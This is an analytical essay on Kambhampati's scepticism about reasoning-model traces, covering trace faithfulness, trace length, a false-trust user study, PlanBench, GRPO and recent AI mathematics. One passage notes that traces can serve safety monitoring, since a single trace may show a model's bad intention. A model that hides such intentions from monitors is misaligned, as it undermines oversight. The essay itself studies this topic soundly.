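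Researchers could test that more directly by altering one intermediate result in a strong model's trace, working out which final answer the altered result implies, and checking whether the model gives it. The problems would have to be too hard for the model to solve without a trace. If the model usually gave the implied answer, it would be using the content of its steps. If it kept its original answer or moved to an unrelated one, Kambhampati's account would look much more plausible. Zhao and colleagues' score can't separate these cases because it records only how far the model moves from its original answer, not which answer it moves to.

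### Small models and hidden traces

Kambhampati's clearest results come from his group's small maze models, but the advantage of swapped traces disappeared in Qwen3-8B, a larger model that is still tiny by current standards. Every researcher Pavlus interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not hold for the newest products.

Outsiders can't check this in models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because the companies don't release raw traces. The nearest evidence comes from large open models, and it is mixed. Zhao and colleagues generally found fewer decorative steps in larger models, but Kimi-K2.6, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, still had about 35%, more than the smaller Nemotron model.

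Kambhampati replies that size doesn't change the kind of training. "There is no extra magic," he told Quanta Magazine. Pavel Izmailov shares Kambhampati's doubt that reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces, and his agreement carries some weight because he was part of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team.

Kambhampati adds that describing reasoning step by step is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". This argument is weaker, because correct traces helped so much on the longer school math problems used by Puduppully and colleagues.

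Larger models do feature in a related dispute over whether the length of a trace tracks human effort. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in 2025 and announced by MIT News, de Varda and colleagues at MIT reported that the length of a model's trace predicts how long people take on the same problems. This held across four kinds of reasoning task, both between easier and harder problems within a task and between tasks. Vankov and colleagues and Hu published separate critical replies in 2026, which *Position* cites in support of the doubts it raises.

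*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports a difference between people and reasoning models that the overall correlation hides. In a public dataset, both people and the five models took longer on harder problems. But on any given problem, models wrote more when they got it wrong than when they got it right, whereas people spent less time on the problems they got wrong, seemingly because they gave up.

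Kambhampati and colleagues explain long traces without appealing to effort. They argue that R1's training divides the reward for an answer equally among the output tokens, which encourages length. For example, if a wrong answer carries a fixed penalty, each token in a 10,000-token output receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token output, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. That would fit Wang's result, but so would the simpler explanation that a model which hasn't found a convincing answer keeps looking for one.

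The MIT result therefore shows that trace length contains information about difficulty, at least for fairly familiar tasks, but not that the words in the trace help produce the answer. Researchers could separate difficulty from familiarity by giving people and models easy problems in unfamiliar forms, as Kambhampati's group did with open grids for its maze models. If a frontier model's traces stayed short on those problems, as people's reaction times presumably would, his explanation of trace length would be much less convincing. The companies could address the larger question of whether frontier traces mean anything by running the experiment with altered steps on their own raw traces and publishing the results.

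### Whether traces help people judge answers

*Position* states that people are more likely to accept wrong answers when they see a trace or its summary than when they see the answer alone. The evidence is a study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They assigned about 25 high school graduates to each of five conditions. Each participant judged eight of R1's answers to math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, and made sure R1 was wrong on exactly half. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

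| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.1 |
| R1's raw trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

The numbers don't support the claim in *Position*. People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a trace, and slightly less often with a summary. Traces made them more likely to accept right answers, so their judgments improved overall. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and this share was lower with traces (41.9%) than without them (47.3%).

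The study is too small to show that traces are harmless. When people saw a trace, the 95% confidence interval for how often they accepted wrong answers ran from 44.3% to 63.4%. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But overall accuracy was the same with traces as with arguments on both sides, and the difference in how often people accepted wrong answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

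Another part of the data better supports Kambhampati's worry. After each judgment, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply that they accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they called helpful, but only 11 of the 49 whose traces they called unhelpful. Traces may therefore make some readers more likely to accept wrong answers and others less likely, with no net effect. Participants may also have called a trace helpful because they had just accepted its answer.

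A lay reader can judge a trace by little except how it sounds, while a specialist can check the steps. In one of the study's examples, R1 was asked to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2 and correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The summary of its trace begins with the false claim that the integrand is symmetric. To a lay reader, both this claim and the next step look like competent mathematics. Someone who knows calculus can see that only the numerator is symmetric, and that the next step needs only that.

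The study deliberately excluded specialists, so it provides little evidence about them. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem did worse with a trace (63.6%) than with nothing (80.0%), but they were still high school graduates judging their own knowledge. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of tools for displaying traces, people given raw traces made 17 correct judgments out of 18. The questions were easy to check, so this shows only that traces needn't mislead readers who can verify the answer anyway. Some participants sensibly became more doubtful when a trace showed repeated hesitation and self-checking.

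Specialists may also use traces for a different purpose than ordinary users, who want to know whether an answer is right. Kambhampati's advice to those users, to check the answer itself, is sound when someone can do that. Korbak and colleagues want to know whether a model is trying to do something it shouldn't. One trace in a thousand in which the model states a bad intention could be valuable to them even if the other 999 are padding, and a verifier that checks only answers might never catch it. Kambhampati's evidence about lay users isn't relevant to that use of traces.

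Repeating the study with more people, and with a second group who know the subjects well, would settle most of this. Reliably detecting a drop from 54% to 44% in the share of wrong answers accepted would take roughly 400 judgments of wrong answers per condition, or about 100 people in each instead of 25. If traces helped specialists but not lay readers reject wrong answers, companies would have a reason to show raw traces only to specialists. If specialists accepted as many wrong answers with a trace as without one, Kambhampati's warning would apply to them too.

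## DeepSeek-R1, o3 and later models: what Kambhampati kept and what he revised

Kambhampati's doubts about language models predate reasoning models. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argued that a language model can't reliably write a working plan or check one, but is good at guessing plans that might work. They proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework in which the model suggests a plan and outside programs, called verifiers, check it. If a verifier can describe the fault it finds, the description goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. With sound verifiers, every plan that passes is correct, however unreliable the model. But somebody has to supply the verifiers, and the model may never guess a plan that passes.

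Kambhampati says the models do approximate retrieval, meaning they produce text that resembles patterns in their training data. The output can be new rather than a copy of a stored answer, but the models don't derive it from the rules of the problem.

### The results that forced an update

PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, includes Blocksworld problems, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time. A second version keeps the rules but disguises the names. Kambhampati and colleagues print part of R1's output on a disguised problem whose goal is to get "object c to crave object a". R1's plan is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a. In the ordinary vocabulary, that means taking d off c, putting d on the table, picking up c and placing it on a.

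The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, as reported in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati's survey of April 2025.

| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 35 | 0.16 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 42.6 |

GPT-4's results fit approximate retrieval very well. It solved a third of the problems in the familiar wording and almost none in the strange wording. The reasoning models' results fit less well. These models also lost a lot of accuracy, which a program working purely from the rules would not, but they still solved about half of the problems in a vocabulary where "attack" means "pick up". People would presumably do worse on the disguised version too, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. On the other hand, PlanBench is public, so a newer model may have seen the disguised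 names in training.

In the April survey, Kambhampati and his co-authors accepted that these models were clearly better. They called them "better generators", which still need verifiers because nothing guarantees that any particular answer is correct. A better generator greatly reduces the number of guesses LLM-Modulo needs. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-4 would need about 600 guesses to find each correct plan for a disguised problem, and o1-preview about two. The 2024 claim that models can't plan had therefore become a claim that they can't guarantee correct plans. Kambhampati and his co-authors wrote that the "jury is still out" on whether reasoning models still do approximate retrieval.

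That verdict covers o1 and R1. OpenAI released o1's successor, o3, in the same month. A search of Kambhampati's posts, talks and podcasts found no dated statement about o3.

### A verifier compiled into the model

Kambhampati still gives verifiers the central role in his account of R1. LLM-Modulo uses verifiers when a model answers a question, while DeepSeek used them during training. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". The April survey describes training as compiling "reasoning into retrieval". Similarly, someone who has worked out 7 × 8 often enough eventually remembers that it is 56.

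*DeepSeek-R1* supports much of this. According to its appendix, the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. This training let it generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. That is close to Kambhampati's description of generating and testing.

The account doesn't explain why the model needs to write so much, since someone who remembers 56 doesn't need to work it out again. Kambhampati's answer is prompt augmentation, the idea that the extra text makes a correct answer easier to retrieve. But then "retrieval" covers a process that may run for tens of thousands of tokens and is hard to distinguish from reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues also mention a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that intelligence is shifting the testing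 into the generating. By that standard, compiling a verifier into a model makes the model more intelligent.

### Spreading the reward over tokens

Kambhampati first guessed that o1 learned its intermediate tokens the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns moves. AlphaZero estimates how good each position is, so it can distinguish promising moves from poor ones long before the game ends. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training method, but R1's turned out to be simpler. R1 was trained with GRPO, which doesn't estimate how good a half-written output is.

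*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), which Kambhampati co-wrote, argues that R1's training hardly counts as reinforcement learning. Normally, a program takes a series of actions that change its situation, and it must learn which of them deserve credit for a later reward. For R1, the situation is the text so far, and each action only adds a token to it. The reward comes at the end and every token gets the same credit, so the whole output might as well be a single action, chosen from a very large set.

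The paper's derivation starts from the quantity that GRPO tries to increase. If you drop two terms that limit the size of each update, what remains is

J = average over outputs i of (A_i / |o_i|) × Σ_t ρ_{i,t}

A_i is again the advantage of output i, and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t in output i under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Samineni and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning (training on examples) could produce nearly the same updates. You would repeatedly sample outputs from the model, sort them with a verifier, and train towards the right ones and away from the wrong ones.

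In their experiments, the two methods usually performed about equally well. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-8B scored 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with the supervised version. The gap was larger in some other tests. On Countdown, the number game, Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 71.4% with GRPO and 65.9% with the supervised version. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on GSM8K and tested on harder math problems, scored 34.0% with GRPO and 49.4% with the supervised version, a difference the researchers call slight.

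The equivalence bears more on whether to call the training "reinforcement learning" than on what a model can learn. The supervised method trains on fresh outputs from the model itself and makes the failed ones less likely, which is much of what people mean by reinforcement learning. Giving every step in an output equal credit also doesn't prevent a model from learning which steps help. Training may reward a blunder in one successful output, but over many outputs, a step that lowers the chance of success will appear more often in the failures.

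A side experiment is better evidence that training brings out abilities the model already has. Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B only to make its wrong answers less probable, without rewarding right ones. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.07% to about 55%, roughly what GRPO achieved. The model can hardly have learned arithmetic this way, so it probably already had the skill but wasn't giving its answers in a usable form. The same training left its Countdown score at zero.

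Studies of models' internals offer some further support. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that GRPO training on tic-tac-toe changed which features dominated in small models but added no new concepts. However, the researchers read activations only at the last token of the prompt, so they would have missed anything that appeared while the model was writing. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning and supervised training change a model's parameters in almost the same way. Its conclusion that the two are effectively equivalent is too strong, because changes that look alike overall can still produce different behavior.

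The paper also argues for Kambhampati's explanation of long traces, which is that dividing by |o_i| penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones and rewards short correct answers more per token than long ones. Samineni and colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, where wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When they trained on correct answers alone, neither kind grew much.

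This is a good explanation of their own results, but it may not apply to R1. The formula for GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. It uses the probability of the whole output, so each token of a wrong answer would receive the full penalty however long the output was. Samineni and colleagues took their formula from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and DeepSeek may have divided by length in practice but left that out of the later formula. Even if it did, the bias comes from the division, not from giving every token equal credit, and a variant called Dr. GRPO removes that bias.

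R1-Zero's training also provides some evidence that longer outputs were useful. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. If only the wrong answers had been getting longer, a higher limit shouldn't have produced more right ones. Samineni and colleagues capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, so their models couldn't have shown such an effect.

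### Whether readable traces made R1 less accurate

Kambhampati often uses R1 as a cautionary tale. He and his colleagues write that DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero on carefully chosen English traces and that its accuracy "worsened". In fact, DeepSeek started again from R1-Zero's base model. It trained that model on readable examples to get a version called Dev1, then used reinforcement learning, with the reward for keeping to one language, to get Dev2. Two more rounds of training on broader data produced R1. The table gives percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1*.

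| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US math competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese math competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Dev1's low math scores support Kambhampati less than they seem to, because Dev1 hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had finished its own. Dev2 is a fairer comparison with R1-Zero. It did worse in both competitions and in science, equally well on MATH-500 and much better at programming. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on three of the five tests. R1's lead on AIME was larger in the first version of DeepSeek's paper, where R1-Zero scored 71.0%, a figure that *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications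 for Generative AI* (2025) repeats.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of readability, because the models also differ in how much other training they had. DeepSeek ran one controlled test that changed only the language reward, using a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Math scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. This suggests that making a model stick to one language slightly lowers its performance, but it doesn't show that making the steps easier to follow lowers accuracy. Dev2's better programming scores suggest that other parts of the training mattered more.

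Kambhampati and colleagues are on firmer ground when they add that DeepSeek didn't show the readable traces to be any more valid.

### A narrower position

In the May 2025 abstract of the position paper, Kambhampati and his coauthors objected to the suggestion that intermediate tokens resemble the steps a person might take. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they also objected to the belief that these tokens give the end user "an interpretable window" into the model, and much of the new material is about users. The exemption for research on how tokens help the model itself must also be new, since the example cited for it, *Thought Anchors*, came out in June 2025.

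The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a trace can mislead an ordinary reader even if the model makes good use of every line. But Kambhampati and colleagues also make a claim about the model. They suggest in their conclusion that any readable meaning may be a coincidence, "rather than the model actually doing internal computations corresponding to those statements". Studies of how tokens help the model could refute this claim.

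The 2026 version also extends LLM-Modulo to models that use outside tools. In LLM-Process-Modulo, verifiers check the model's tool calls while it works, instead of waiting for a final answer. This makes sense for actions that can't be undone, and it doesn't require trusting the text the model produces between calls.

Kambhampati has doubts about models' ability to plan, but he and his colleagues still warn of misplaced trust among users and reliance on traces for safety monitoring. They take no position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and his doubts about planning don't imply a position either way.

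### "We are in wondrous times"

Kambhampati commented in Quanta Magazine on the unit distance proof of May 2026. Since Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, most mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best possible, but OpenAI's model found an infinite family of better ones. Kambhampati still held that models do approximate retrieval, while Bubeck saw human-like reasoning in the proof. Kambhampati compared intermediate tokens to words you mumble to jog your memory, where it hardly matters what the words are, though related ones may help.

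The retrieval view has some support here. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the proof depends crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to three earlier groups of mathematicians. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* also describes the proof as no radical break with earlier progress. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg, who hadn't expected AI to solve major problems, calls its power in mathematics undeniable. She thinks a key ingredient is that models have taken in all past mathematics, which no person can do.

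But the earlier ideas had been available to everyone, and nobody had used them to disprove the conjecture. The model had to identify relevant ideas developed for other purposes and combine them into an argument that was valid at every step. Much of what mathematicians do would also count as retrieval if this does.

OpenAI's October 2026 release is a broader test because it covers many problems. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that the release contained 722 papers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

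The success rate of about 9% fits the view of the model as a generator whose output needs checking. So does OpenAI's withdrawal of three of the papers over a sign error a day after releasing them, which Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Readers can trust those results without trusting the model or its traces, which is what Kambhampati has recommended since 2024.

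The single prompts fit less well with LLM-Modulo, which has the model try again whenever a verifier finds a fault. They don't rule out such a loop, because one prompt can start a long run that includes checking. Goldberg's example of a successful one-shot prompt tells the model to keep trying, check its results and build a certificate in Lean. The model's behavior on the other 3,600 or so problems would matter more. If it mostly produced wrong proofs that OpenAI had to filter out, it still depends on an outside test, like the generator in Kambhampati's framework. If it usually recognized that it had failed, it is doing much of the testing itself, which is compatible with his compiled-verifier account but not with his 2024 claim that models can't check their own work.

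Approximate retrieval is now the hardest of Kambhampati's claims to defend. In 2024 it led to a risky prediction, that a model would fail if someone changed the names in a familiar problem, and GPT-4 did fail. It leads to no comparable prediction about new proofs, because almost any proof draws on earlier work and so counts as approximate retrieval. Researchers could adapt the PlanBench test to get one. They could take problems that the October model solved, replace the standard terms and notation with invented ones, define each in the prompt, and run the model again. A collapse like GPT-4's would be strong evidence for Kambhampati's view. If the model solved nearly as many as before, "retrieval" would be a poor description of what it does.
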